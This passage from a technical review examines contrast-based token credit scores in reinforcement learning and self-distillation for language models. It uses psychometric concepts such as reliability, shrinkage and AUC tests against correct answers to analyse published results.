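*AVSD* (2026), a method that combines several kinds of hint, uses a similar check on single tokens. It takes the 20 tokens with the largest scores in a wrong rollout and counts the positive ones as errors. Scores from a single kind of hint had inconsistent signs. But a wrong rollout can contain many good steps, so some of the positive scores counted as errors may have been right.

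The Spearman–Brown formula fits RLCSD only approximately, because RLCSD averages the probabilities under the wrong hints and then takes the logarithm. Li and colleagues note that this generally differs from averaging the log-probabilities. Suppose a token repeats a mistake from one of four wrong hints. Its probability is 0.5 under that hint, 0.02 under each of the other three and 0.1 under the correct hint.

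| What is averaged over the wrong hints | Average probability | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.14 | −0.34 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.045 | +0.80 |

Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-probabilities turns a reward for the mistake into a penalty, because a single hint containing the same mistake is enough to raise the average. This may explain part of the improvement in signs better than a reduction in random error.

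Averaging probabilities instead of log-probabilities matters less when the wrong hints give a token similar probabilities. If a token's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats across four wrong hints, averaging the probabilities lowers the contrast score by only about 0.015 nats compared with averaging the log-probabilities. The reduction is larger for tokens whose log-probabilities vary more.

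Averaging also can't remove the error caused by a hint that contains the answer being scored. If a wrong rollout is one of its own four hints, each of the rollout's tokens has a probability close to 1 under that hint. If a harmless token has a probability of 0.3 under the correct hint and the other three wrong ones, its average over the wrong hints becomes 0.475, and its contrast score is −0.46 instead of 0. The score of a token with a probability of 0.99 barely changes. The rollout's less predictable tokens are therefore penalized whether or not they are mistakes.

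This is another repeatable bias. In the ablation, allowing it lowered the score by 1.6 points on mathematics and 4.5 on logic, although the drop on logic could be due to chance.

### A second estimate of the same contrast

*Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence*, from October 2026, introduces PACE, a method for questions about images that measures a contrast twice, once with the image and once with a blank in its place. PACE adds 1.5 times the contrast with the image to 0.5 times the contrast with the blank. The second contrast is meant as a moderate second estimate of how strongly a token supports the correct answer.

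The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks. The token score had either the same weight in every response or more weight in responses that became much more probable with both the correct hint and the image.

| Token score | Same weight (%) | Adaptive weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the image only | 57.06 | 57.72 |
| 1.5 × contrast with image + 0.5 × contrast without | 57.23 | 58.47 |
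| 2 × contrast with image − contrast without | 57.68 | 57.34 |

Adding the second contrast improved results by 0.17 points with the same weight and by 0.75 points with adaptive weights. But with the same weight, subtracting it worked better than adding it. If the two contrasts were repeated measurements of one true score, subtracting the second should have made results worse.

Accuracy also varied irregularly with the multiplier on the second contrast. With adaptive weights, multipliers of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gave accuracies of 57.7%, 57.5%, 58.1%, 58.5%, 57.1% and 57.4%. These jumps are about as large as the gain, so the gain could be mostly chance. The multiplier on the first contrast increased at the same time, so the score also grew overall.

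Psychometric theory suggests that this second estimate will add little, because both contrasts use the same hints and wording, so their errors are probably correlated. If each contrast has a reliability of 0.5, their simple average has a reliability of 0.67 when the errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.56 when they correlate at 0.6. Using new hints for the second contrast would make its errors more independent.

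The subtraction mattered much more. Training on the effect of the image alone, with only the correct hint, gave 51.05%, below the untrained model's 52.09%. During training, the average of this one-sided score rose from 0.20 to 0.42 nats, while the average hint contrasts stayed within 0.02 of zero.

PACE caps token weights at 1.2 before rescaling them, so even a bias that is equal for all tokens can erase the differences between their weights. A shift of 0.4 nats multiplies each weight by 1.49 before the cap is applied, and many tokens then hit the cap and get the same weight. Without the cap, a uniform shift would not change the tokens' relative weights.

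The comparison also included RLCSD with a single wrong hint, which scored 0.3 to 2.1 points below GRPO on four models. Pan and colleagues' own version with one wrong hint had also scored slightly below GRPO on mathematics. PACE gained less with smaller models, which the paper attributes to noisier contrasts, though it did not measure the noise. The stable averages show only that shifts common to all tokens cancel. The paper does not compare the contrast's variance with that of the separate log-probabilities, leaving this to future work.

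## Tests against correct answers: random noise or systematic error

A contrast score can fail in training because it is mostly random error, or because it consistently measures something other than correctness. Comparing scores with correct answers helps distinguish the two, because averaging over a long response cancels most of the random error but not the systematic error.

### What an ideal score would measure

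Suppose a model has written half a solution and has two options for the next token.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance of success after it | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Probability among rollouts that succeed | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Probability among rollouts that fail | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Difference between the two log-probabilities | +0.85 | −1.39 |

The chance of success before the choice is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Of all rollouts from this point, 42% have token A and succeed, which is 84% of the successes. Another 18% have token A and fail, which is 36% of the failures. Token A is therefore 2.33 times as common among successes as among failures, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85.

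The identity from Bayes' rule mentioned in the first section gives the same figure from the chances of success alone:

log p(token | success) − log p(token | failure) = log-odds of success after the token − log-odds before it

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.85 when p is 0.7 and 0 when p is 0.5. Every option has the same log-odds before the token, so the difference ranks the options by their chance of success.

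Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for one-sided scores in *Beyond Entropy*. A token's log-probability among successful rollouts, minus its log-probability among all rollouts, equals the log of the ratio of the chance of success after the token to the chance before it. This gives log(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 for A and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for B, so A again ranks above B.

Scores that rank tokens correctly can still mislead training if the gaps between them are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose true values are 0, 1 and 2, and whose scores are 0, 1 and 4. Moving probability from the middle token equally to the other two leaves the expected true value unchanged but raises the expected score, so training would reward a pointless change.

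Scores that were exactly right would also separate correct rollouts from wrong ones. Suppose each token's score is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. When the scores in a rollout are added up, the intermediate chances cancel, leaving the final result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the starting chance. On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, every correct rollout would total +0.6 and every wrong one −0.4.

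Scores that only ranked the alternative tokens correctly would separate correct rollouts from wrong ones less clearly. But correct rollouts would still have higher totals on average if one subtracted the average score over the alternatives at each position. As Nguyen and colleagues argue, a score that doesn't separate correct rollouts from wrong ones is therefore unlikely to rank single tokens well.

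### Prompts that imitate success and failure

Nobody knows the true success and failure probabilities, so contrast scores use a model's probabilities under two prompts instead. A token's overall probability is a weighted average of its probabilities among successes and among failures, so it must lie between them. In the example, A's overall probability is 0.6, which is between 0.84 among successes and 0.36 among failures. If the prompts imitated success and failure correctly, any token that became more likely under one prompt would therefore become less likely under the other, which is simple to check.

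Real prompts fail this check badly in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*. In one pair, the solution was called brilliant and correct in the first prompt and terrible and wrong in the second. Between 8% and 10% of tokens, depending on model size, shifted noticeably under both prompts. Of these, 91.4% to 95.8% shifted in the same direction.

The contrast score could still be right, since shifts shared by the two log-probabilities cancel. But its agreement with Bayes' rule would then have to come from the small difference that remains, and the two log-probabilities can't both be good imitations.

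A hint may also contain too little information. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an answer can provide at most log 1000, or 6.9 nats, of information about an entire rollout. Li, Hong and Lan (2026) point out in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* that this averages about 0.014 nats per token over a rollout of around 500 tokens. In their measurements, hints shifted Qwen3-8B's log-probabilities by an average of 0.039 nats on AIME, where the hint was only the answer, and 0.90 nats on a benchmark where it was a full worked solution. Most of the shift on AIME came near the final answer.

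Measurement error can easily hide true differences this small, so low reliability is a plausible problem for hints that contain only an answer.

Li, Hong and Lan use a successful rollout for the same question as the hint. This rollout is an exact sample from the success distribution, but a model given one sample may not reproduce that distribution. In their tests, the scores of a failed rollout stayed near zero while it matched the successful one, jumped at the first difference and faded over the next 10 to 15 tokens. But two correct solutions also differ somewhere, so the first difference isn't always the mistake.

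### Chance-level scores on competition mathematics

Nguyen and colleagues, at Salesforce, compared two-sided scores with correctness. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME. A separate language model read each problem, its reference solution, the rollout and the checker's verdict. It then wrote two hints, a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one.

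They centered each token's contrast score by subtracting the average score over the alternatives at that position. They then limited the size of the result and averaged it over the rollout. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random correct rollout scores above a random wrong one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The AUC was 0.505, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.483 to 0.524. Adjusting for response length lowered it to 0.474. In a control, both hints were identical, so only rounding could produce a nonzero score. Among rollouts with a complete final answer, the AUC was 0.503 for the control and 0.506 for the real score.

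Yet the hints and rollouts contained enough information to do much better. An external language model with the same inputs chose the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases, or 94%. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the confidence interval is about 85%. This figure is roughly comparable to an AUC, which also measures how often the better of two items is ranked higher.

The external model may have been more capable than gpt-oss-20b. It could also write out its reasoning before deciding, while a contrast score comes from a single pass over finished text. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* cites several studies in which finding an error in a solution required generating text or reasoning explicitly.

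One-sided scores did no better. In one set of rollouts, the total score was negative for 99.3% of correct rollouts and 99.5% of wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.512. Negative totals are expected because the rollouts come from the model without the hint, and no other set of probabilities can give that model's text a higher log-probability on average. So if every rollout has the same fixed hint, a one-sided score is never positive on average, however good the hint is.

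### Can random noise explain an AUC of 0.505?

If single-token scores were noisy but valid, averaging them should make the signal detectable. Suppose correct and wrong rollouts differ in their true average score, and that differences between rollouts make up 5% of the variance in token scores, with independent noise making up the rest. A single token's score then has a reliability of 0.05 as a measure of its rollout, but by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of 1,000 tokens has a reliability of 0.98.

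The result depends on how strong the signal is and how independent the errors are. If each block of 20 neighboring tokens shares one error, a rollout of 1,000 tokens contains only 50 independent errors.

| Signal as a share of token variance | Independent errors in 1,000 tokens | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.50 |

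If the errors are independent, uneven scores don't undermine this calculation, because the error in an average depends only on the total variance of the errors, however unevenly it is spread across tokens. Real scores are very uneven. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), 3% of tokens had one-sided scores of at least 1 nat in either direction, and they accounted for 52% of the total size of all scores.

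Even the lower reliabilities in the table would not bring the AUC down to chance. Suppose the rollout averages would have an AUC of 0.80 without error and are normally distributed, with the same spread for correct and wrong rollouts. A reliability of 0.50 within each group would lower the AUC to 0.72, and a reliability of 0.34 would lower it to 0.69. The AUC would fall to 0.524, the top of Nguyen and colleagues' confidence interval, only if reliability were about 0.005. With 1,000 independent errors, the signal variance would then have to be about five millionths of the token variance.

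Independent noise in the tokens therefore does not plausibly explain the result. One remaining possibility is that the score lacks validity, meaning that it would have little to do with correctness even without noise.

The other possibility is an error shared by all the tokens in a rollout, which averaging over tokens can't remove. Each rollout in this study had its own pair of explanations, so an oddity in their wording could have affected every token in that rollout. Writing new explanations for the same rollouts and correlating the two sets of averages would show how large this error is. The error's variance would have to be nearly 200 times the variance of the true averages to hide a true AUC of 0.80, and still about 17 times to hide a true AUC of 0.60.

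### Weak points in the test

The AUC of 0.505 describes the score after several processing steps, some of which may have removed information. In a separate experiment on biology questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that centering lowered the AUC from 0.924 to 0.751 with one version of a model and from 0.813 to 0.626 with another. A similar loss on the AIME could have hidden a modest signal. The finding still applies to training, because the training runs also used centered scores.

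Limiting the size of the scores could also have removed information. Some versions first capped the contrast score at 2 nats in either direction. The final limit replaced each centered score with 0.5 × tanh(score / 0.5), which turns 1 into 0.48 and 5 into 0.50. If a few very large scores contained most of the evidence about correctness, this limit would make them nearly the same size as many weaker scores.

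The two hints also differed in form. The helpful explanation hid some numbers and often included formatting advice, while the wrong one stated specific wrong numbers. This difference would not change the AUC if it affected every rollout equally. But a wrong number in the hint makes that number more likely wherever it appears in a rollout, including in steps where it is correct.

Pan and colleagues checked average signs with both hints in the same template and got a very different result. They found positive averages for 98.9% of correct rollouts and under 8% of wrong ones. If both figures applied to the same score, its AUC would be above 0.9. Some of this separation may come from the final answer, since a correct hint ends with the same answer as a correct rollout. Even so, two-sided scores evidently can sometimes separate correct rollouts from wrong ones.

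Mistakes by the checker could also pull an AUC towards 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues audited 49 cases in which many rollouts agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, and found that 18 of the answers were equivalent to it. However, these were unusual cases selected for the audit. If the labels were wrong at random and half of the rollouts were correct, 46% of the labels would have to be wrong to lower an AUC from 0.80 to 0.524.

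### Feedback from another rollout

Another problem is that when a hint is written about a particular rollout, the score may measure how well the hint matches that rollout, whether or not the rollout is correct. For example, if a critique includes "don't divide by 4", that is because the student divided by 4.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by scoring each rollout with feedback about a different rollout for the same question.

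| Source of the feedback | AUC | AUC adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Same rollout | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Another rollout, with some numbers hidden | 0.512 | 0.485 |
| Another rollout, as correct and incorrect facts | 0.416 | 0.446 |

The score in the first row looks slightly better than chance, but its confidence interval runs from 0.500 to 0.673, and the advantage disappears when the feedback comes from another rollout. The score in the last row tends to be higher for wrong rollouts, but comparing only rollouts for the same question raises its AUC to 0.587. This suggests that the score varies with the question for reasons unrelated to correctness.

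Taking feedback from another rollout removes only one source of bias. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with feedback that favors option 1 90% of the time and is unrelated to the response it scores. If option 0 is correct, training on this feedback still makes the model worse.

### Training on the scores

Nguyen and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b in five ways that added the two-sided score to an outcome reward. They compared these with GRPO on the outcome reward alone, using four attempts per AIME question.

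| Training signal | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 64.2 |
| Plus token score, with less weight where the model is confident | 33.9 |
| Plus token score, after capping the contrast at 2 nats | 27.5 |
| Plus token score, with both changes | 30.0 |
| Plus token score and a full penalty for drifting from a reference model | 24.2 |
| Plus token score and a partial version of that penalty | 25.0 |

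The losses are far larger than the uncertainty from having few questions. Even for the best variant, the 95% interval for the loss runs from 18 to 43 points. But each method had only one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

Unfinished answers don't explain the losses. The model trained on outcomes alone ran out of space in 23% of its attempts, compared with at most 4% for the others. About 84% of its completed answers were correct, while none of the other variants got above 36%.

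Random noise could have contributed to these results. Noise unrelated to the choice of token does not push a model in any direction on average, but enough of it can obscure the outcome reward and stop the model from improving. The training results are therefore weaker evidence of the type of error than the AUC is.

The score had most of its influence where the model was uncertain. In a separate run, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the tokens by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many alternatives. The tenth with the highest entropy accounted for 57% to 71% of the total size of the token rewards.

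Centering causes part of this concentration, because it multiplies a token's advantage over its alternatives by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If a token scores 1 nat higher than its alternatives do on average, its centered score is 0.7 when p is 0.3, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. The concentration is not necessarily an error, because a model has a real choice to make at uncertain positions. But at many of them the choice is only one of style, such as "So" or "Therefore", and a systematic preference for one style would have its greatest effect there.

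### Biology questions

The same test gave much better results on biology questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the method of Hübotter and colleagues, which uses one-sided scores. The hint was one sentence stating the correct answer.

| Reasoning mode | AUC before centering | AUC within the same question | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
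|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.924 | 0.833 | 31.5 | 58.3 |
| On | 0.813 | 0.709 | 26.3 | 54.3 |

The accuracy figures come from 50 questions outside the training set, with eight attempts at each. Accuracy rose by 27 to 28 points when the scores separated correct rollouts from wrong ones, and fell by a large amount when they did not. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking the AUC before training.

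Two cases are weak support for a general rule, especially since the model, subject, hints and training method all differed between them. A high AUC also doesn't prove that the scores of individual reasoning steps are right. A hint that contains the correct answer raises the probability of the tokens that state that answer, and this alone could separate correct rollouts from wrong ones. In a short response, those tokens would make up a large part of the average.

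### Judging safety

A difference in safety may be easier to imitate with prompts than a difference in correctness, because a model can write an unethical reply when the prompt asks for one, but it can recognize a wrong step only if it can work out the right one.

Liu and colleagues tested how often the sign of their contrast reward matched GPT-4's choice of the better of two replies. They also asked the Llama 2 models directly which reply was better. The replies came either from an existing safety dataset or from the model itself.

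| Method | Model | Agreement on existing replies (%) | Agreement on the model's own replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Llama 2 7B | 51.8 | 55.5 |
| Asking the model | Llama 2 13B | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Asking the model | Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Contrast reward | Llama 2 7B | 53.8 | 77.4 |
| Contrast reward | Llama 2 13B | 54.4 | 81.6 |

On the models' own replies, the 7B model's contrast reward did much better than the answers of a model ten times its size. The reward also agreed with human annotators 79% of the time. The log-probabilities evidently contained information that was missing from the small models' answers. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics.

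The comparison gives the contrast reward an advantage, though, because the same two prompts generated and scored the replies. The difference in log-probabilities detects very well which prompt produced a reply. If the positive prompt usually produced the better reply, detecting the prompt would be enough for high agreement.

But the reward also contained information about quality. GPT-4 preferred the reply from the positive prompt in 35% of pairs with a reward between 0 and 10 nats, and in 80% of pairs with a reward above 30 nats. Wins also became more frequent as the reward increased when both replies came from the same prompt.

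On existing replies, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance and was no higher for larger rewards. Because the model and method were the same and the reward was again a sum over many tokens, independent noise should have cancelled about as well as it did for the model's own replies. Systematic differences explain this result better, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' caveat about text from other sources.

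### Checking single tokens by resampling

Xu and colleagues tested the scores of single tokens, which comparing whole rollouts can't do. They gave a Qwen2.5 mathematics model 500 problems and computed one-sided scores with the reference answer as the hint. In each rollout, they found the first token whose score passed a threshold. They then generated 16 continuations from just after that token and counted how many were correct.

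Accuracy was about 57% at a threshold of zero. It fell to about 48% for tokens that the hint made at least ten times less likely, and stayed flat for tokens that the hint made more likely. Xu and colleagues conclude that the score reliably indicates correctness, especially for wrong tokens.

The effect of negative scores is in the right direction, but its size is far from what Bayes' rule predicts. If the hint worked like true knowledge of success, a token that the hint made ten times less likely would cut the chance of success to a tenth, from 57% to about 6%. No token can raise a 57% chance of success above 100%, so a positive score above log(1/0.57), or 0.56 nats, must partly reflect something other than the change in the chance of success.

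Even the drop to 48% may overstate how well the score works. Harder problems could produce more tokens with very negative scores, and continuations on those problems would fail more often even if the tokens did no harm. Comparing continuations generated from just before and just after each token would show how much the token changed the chance of success.

The score clearly helped in training. Xu and colleagues added it to the GRPO advantage and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct, averaged over seven benchmarks. Over three runs with a 7B model, the average was 69.4%, compared with 62.4% for GRPO alone, and the standard deviation between runs was below one point for both methods. Xu and colleagues gave the score little weight. A token that became ten times less likely lost only 0.06 from its advantage, while the variants in the Salesforce study that simply added the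 score could change the advantage by up to 0.5.

The gain did not depend entirely on the correct answer. In an alternative prompt format, Xu and colleagues compared hints containing the reference solution with hints containing a fixed solution to an unrelated problem. The average over the seven benchmarks was 66.4% with the reference solution and 64.4% with the unrelated one, compared with 62.5% for GRPO in the same set of experiments. The unrelated solution thus produced about half of the gain, although these were single runs.

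### Hints that reveal nothing about the problem

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, studied unrelated hints in more detail. They used the self-distillation method of Zhao and colleagues, but in some versions replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with other text. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

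| Text in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.7 |
| Solution to the problem | 23.1 |
| Final answer to the problem only | 15.3 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 26.1 |
| One fixed solution to an algebra problem | 28.5 |
| The same solution with an error that changes its answer | 29.6 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |
| A trivial example, 1 + 1 | 4.3 |

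The best result came from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. With Qwen3-8B, solutions to other problems also beat the correct ones, by 9 to 11 points on each competition. Each figure comes from one training run, so the order of the top rows may be due to chance. But much of the benefit evidently doesn't require information about whether a particular token is correct.

Random noise can't explain these results either, since it would not produce large gains with one kind of text and large losses with another. The text seems to change the teacher's general writing style, and the student learns it. Better accuracy after training therefore doesn't prove that a score validly measures each token's contribution, because a systematic effect like this can also improve accuracy. A two-sided score would cancel much of this effect, including any useful part.

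Other studies describe harmful systematic effects. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of *Privileged, but Biased* (2026), Harne and colleagues found that a teacher with a reference solution follows that solution's path more closely than correctness. Much of the training signal fell on punctuation and common words, and the signal's average size was the same for correct and wrong rollouts. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), Kaur, Ri and colleagues found that such teachers can suppress exploratory tokens at uncertain steps, where a model might otherwise try another approach.

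The outcome can also depend on whether the trained model uses its reasoning mode during testing. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), after 60 steps of self-distillation, one model scored 0.9 points lower than before on five mathematics competitions with that mode off and 2.3 points higher with it on.

A more specific test measures the score at the steps where a rollout goes wrong. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of hint on three agent benchmarks. How much a hint helped the teacher solve a task was a poor predictor of how much the student would learn from it. The strength of the signal at mistaken steps, relative to other steps, was a better predictor, and choosing hints by this measure worked better than choosing them at random.

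## Other corrections: weighting, shrinking and anchoring the score

Averaging over hints and matching the templates both reduce the error in a contrast score. Psychometrics offers several other corrections, but most estimate one person's true score or the correlation between two tests, so not all of them help when the score is a reward.

### Shrinking scores toward the mean

A person who scores far above average on a test has probably had some good luck. Truman Kelley's formula allows for this by moving the observed score toward the group's mean. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give the 1947 version:

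estimated true score = R × observed score + (1 − R) × mean

Here R is the reliability. If the group taking Harvill's test has a mean of 50 and the reliability is 0.8, a person who scores 60 gets an estimate of 58. In the token example, where the reliability was 0.5, an observed contrast of +0.4 shrinks to +0.2 if the mean contrast is zero.

If all tokens have the same reliability, the formula multiplies every score by the same number and shifts it by the same amount, so the order of the tokens stays the same. An algorithm that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation would undo the correction. If the algorithm adds the contrast score to an outcome reward, multiplying by 0.5 only halves the score's weight, which researchers can choose anyway. The shift can matter when training depends on the score's sign. With a mean of +0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, a score of −0.06 becomes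 +0.02, and training would reinforce the token instead of suppressing it.

Shrinkage changes the order of tokens only if their reliabilities differ. The earlier illustration based on Pan and colleagues' figures gave reliabilities of 0.95 for style tokens and 0.54 for mathematical ones. If both kinds have a mean of zero, a style token at +0.30 shrinks to +0.29 and a mathematical token at +0.40 shrinks to +0.22, so the style token ranks higher. On average, style scores go from about three times as large as mathematical scores to more than five times as large. Kelley's formula treats consistent bias as part of the true score, and much of the style shift seems to be bias, so this correction would probably make the reward worse.

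Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, points out that regressed estimates violate some assumptions of classical test theory, including that each person's errors average zero. With a reliability of 0.5 and a mean of zero, a token with a true contrast of +2 nats gets an estimate of +1 on average, however often the measurement is repeated. The few tokens that decide whether a solution works could therefore be consistently underrated.

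### Giving noisy tokens less weight

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, August 2026) uses the entropy of DPO's reference model to help identify which tokens are noisy. The method starts from DPO's log-ratio for each token, without using opposing prompts. It gives each log-ratio its own weight, whereas ordinary DPO adds them with equal weights to get the reward for a response.

The theory behind the weights treats each log-ratio as a true reward plus an independent error. The aim is to minimize the error variance of the weighted sum while keeping the total weighted size of the true rewards fixed. Increasing a token's weight adds signal in proportion to the size of its true reward, and it adds variance in proportion to the weight times the error variance. At the optimum, the last bit of signal costs the same amount of variance for every token, which gives

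best weight ∝ size of true reward / error variance

If two tokens both have a true reward of 0.2, but their error variances are 0.04 and 0.01, the second should get four times the weight of the first.

Neither quantity in the formula is observable. Se-DPO uses the size of the observed log-ratio in place of the true reward, so a token with a large error also gets extra weight. To test whether entropy tracks error variance, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model with DPO and measured how much each token's log-ratio varied across checkpoints in the second half of training. The rank correlation between this variance and entropy was 0.86.

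But the variation across checkpoints includes real changes as well as measurement error, because the model was still learning. Low entropy also does not guarantee high reliability, because the true reward of a nearly certain token may be as small as its error. The correlation was weaker among tokens with large log-ratios.

Dividing the size of the log-ratio by the entropy did not consistently work better than using either quantity alone. Se-DPO therefore computes the weights with a tiny neural network that takes both quantities as inputs. The network is trained on the same DPO objective as the main model, which does not require the weights to match reliability. For highly weighted tokens, the weights had almost no rank correlation with the variance across the final checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network does not simply amplify noisy tokens, but it is not evidence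 that the network gives those tokens less weight.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the trained model's responses with those of a version of GPT-4, and the result is the trained model's win percentage. On MT-Bench, the judge rates each response out of 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
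| Weights set early in training, then frozen | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Continually updating the weights helped much more than freezing them. One reason may be that the important tokens change during training. In a separate run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still in that group at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

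The drop on MT-Bench is a reason for caution about using such weights for reasoning. In a similar run, Se-DPO scored 9.6 for writing and only 3.9 for mathematics, although there is no matching breakdown for DPO. Giving less weight to high-entropy positions could remove useful signal along with the noise. In Nguyen and colleagues' failed training runs, the variant that instead gave less weight to positions where the model was confident lost the least accuracy.

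### Ignoring small scores

Kelley's formula works poorly when most true contrasts are zero and a few are large. In an earlier example, five of 100 tokens had a true contrast of 2 nats and the rest had none. With an error variance of 0.04, the reliability was 0.83. Shrinkage would lower the scores of those five tokens to about 1.67 on average and leave most of the noise in the other 95. Setting every score below 1 nat to zero would remove almost all of that noise and leave the five scores unchanged, because 1 nat is five error standard deviations from the true value of either group.

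In *CTRL-RAG*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply such a threshold to whole responses. They train models to answer questions from a set of retrieved documents, only some of which contain the evidence. Their one-sided score is how much a response's log-probability falls when one supporting document is removed from the set. They remove each supporting document in turn and use the largest fall. If the score is below the threshold, the reward is zero. Otherwise they divide the score by the square root of the response's length in tokens.

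| Reward | Question answering (%) | Faithfulness to documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 78.1 | 73.8 |
| Contrast score | 82.1 | 78.3 |
| Contrast score with threshold | 82.7 | 78.6 |

The contrast score helped far more than the threshold, which added 0.6 and 0.3 points. Gains that small could easily be due to chance. Pan and colleagues' cutoff for single tokens also made little difference.

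The threshold in *CTRL-RAG* is also stricter for short responses than for long ones. If each token adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the total error has a standard deviation of 1 nat for 100 tokens and 2 nats for 400. With a threshold of 2 nats, a response that doesn't depend on the document would pass by chance 2% of the time if it has 100 tokens and 16% of the time if it has 400. Dividing the score difference by the square root of the response's length before applying the threshold would make these rates equal.

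### Subtracting more or less than the whole second score

A contrast score is X − Y, but X − bY might be a better measure for some b other than 1. In *The Measurement of Growth*, Lord (1956) derived a regression formula for estimating a student's true gain from both test scores, and showed with an example how poorly simple subtraction can estimate that gain.

Cronbach and Furby's reasoning is that each score contains information about the other. Among students with the same first score, those who do better on the second test probably had a higher true score on the first test too. Likewise, if two tokens have the same observed log-probability under the positive prompt, the one with the higher observed log-probability under the negative prompt probably has a slightly higher true value under both.

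In the token example, both log-probabilities had a variance of 4 and a reliability of 0.995, and they correlated at 0.99. Correcting each one separately with Kelley's formula gives 0.995 × (X − Y), which removes almost none of the error. Lord's regression gives 0.5 × (X − Y), the same as applying Kelley's formula to the contrast score, so again the order of the tokens does not change. The multiplier is also hard to estimate, since it would be 0.3 if both reliabilities were 0.993 and 0.7 if they were 0.997.

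Regression changes the order when the two scores differ in variance or reliability. Suppose again that the positive prompt raises the standard deviation of X to 2.2 nats and everything else stays the same. The table compares plain subtraction, Lord's estimate, and a score that subtracts just enough of Y to be uncorrelated with Y.

| Score | Reliability | Correlation with X |
|---|---|---|
| X − Y | 0.65 | 0.61 |
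| 0.52X − 0.48Y | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| X − 1.09Y | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Lord's estimate is the most reliable of the three and is closer to the true difference than plain subtraction. But it achieves this by adding a little of X back in, so it mostly rewards tokens for being predictable. Subtracting more than all of Y makes the score less reliable but probably more useful, so reliability can't determine b. A better way to choose b would be to try several values on rollouts with known outcomes and compare their AUCs.

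Cronbach and Furby also recommend adding other information about each person to the regression, and calculating within subgroups when samples are large enough. For tokens, the subgroups could be style words and mathematical symbols. This would improve the estimates of the true contrasts but also pull each "Wait" toward the average for style words. Training would then reward or punish the kind of word more than the choice to use it at a particular point.

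### Subtracting what an unrelated question explains

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, tested partial subtraction in training. Their method, CREDIT, addresses the problem that a one-sided score can reward stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" as much as the choice of algorithm. It keeps the response and the feedback, replaces the question with another one from the same batch, and computes the log-probabilities again. It then subtracts a fraction λ of the result:

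score = log p(token | question, feedback) − log p(token | question) − λ log p(token | other question, feedback)

Suppose λ is 0.1. A stock phrase might have a probability of 0.9 per token even with the wrong question, so each of its tokens gains only 0.01 nats from the last term. A word specific to the problem, with a probability of 0.01 under the wrong question, gains 0.46 nats. That is a large gain for such a small λ, since the average hint effects that Pan and colleagues measured were a tenth or a quarter of a nat.

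Values of λ from 0.05 to 0.1 worked best on programming questions, and larger values did steadily worse. With λ at 0.5, the part of the signal that depended on the question fell from about 0.18 to 0.07 during training. Shen and colleagues suspect that subtracting too much weakens the training signal, which leads the model to write more generic text, which weakens the signal further. Some of the generic part may also be useful, since Ichihara and colleagues got good results using solutions to unrelated problems as hints.

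Across four science subjects and a tool-use test, Qwen3-8B's accuracy averaged 66.0% without the extra term and 67.0% with it, while OLMo-3-7B's averaged 63.8% without it and 68.2% with it. But more than half of OLMo-3-7B's gain came from biology, where the 95% confidence intervals extend more than 11 points either way.

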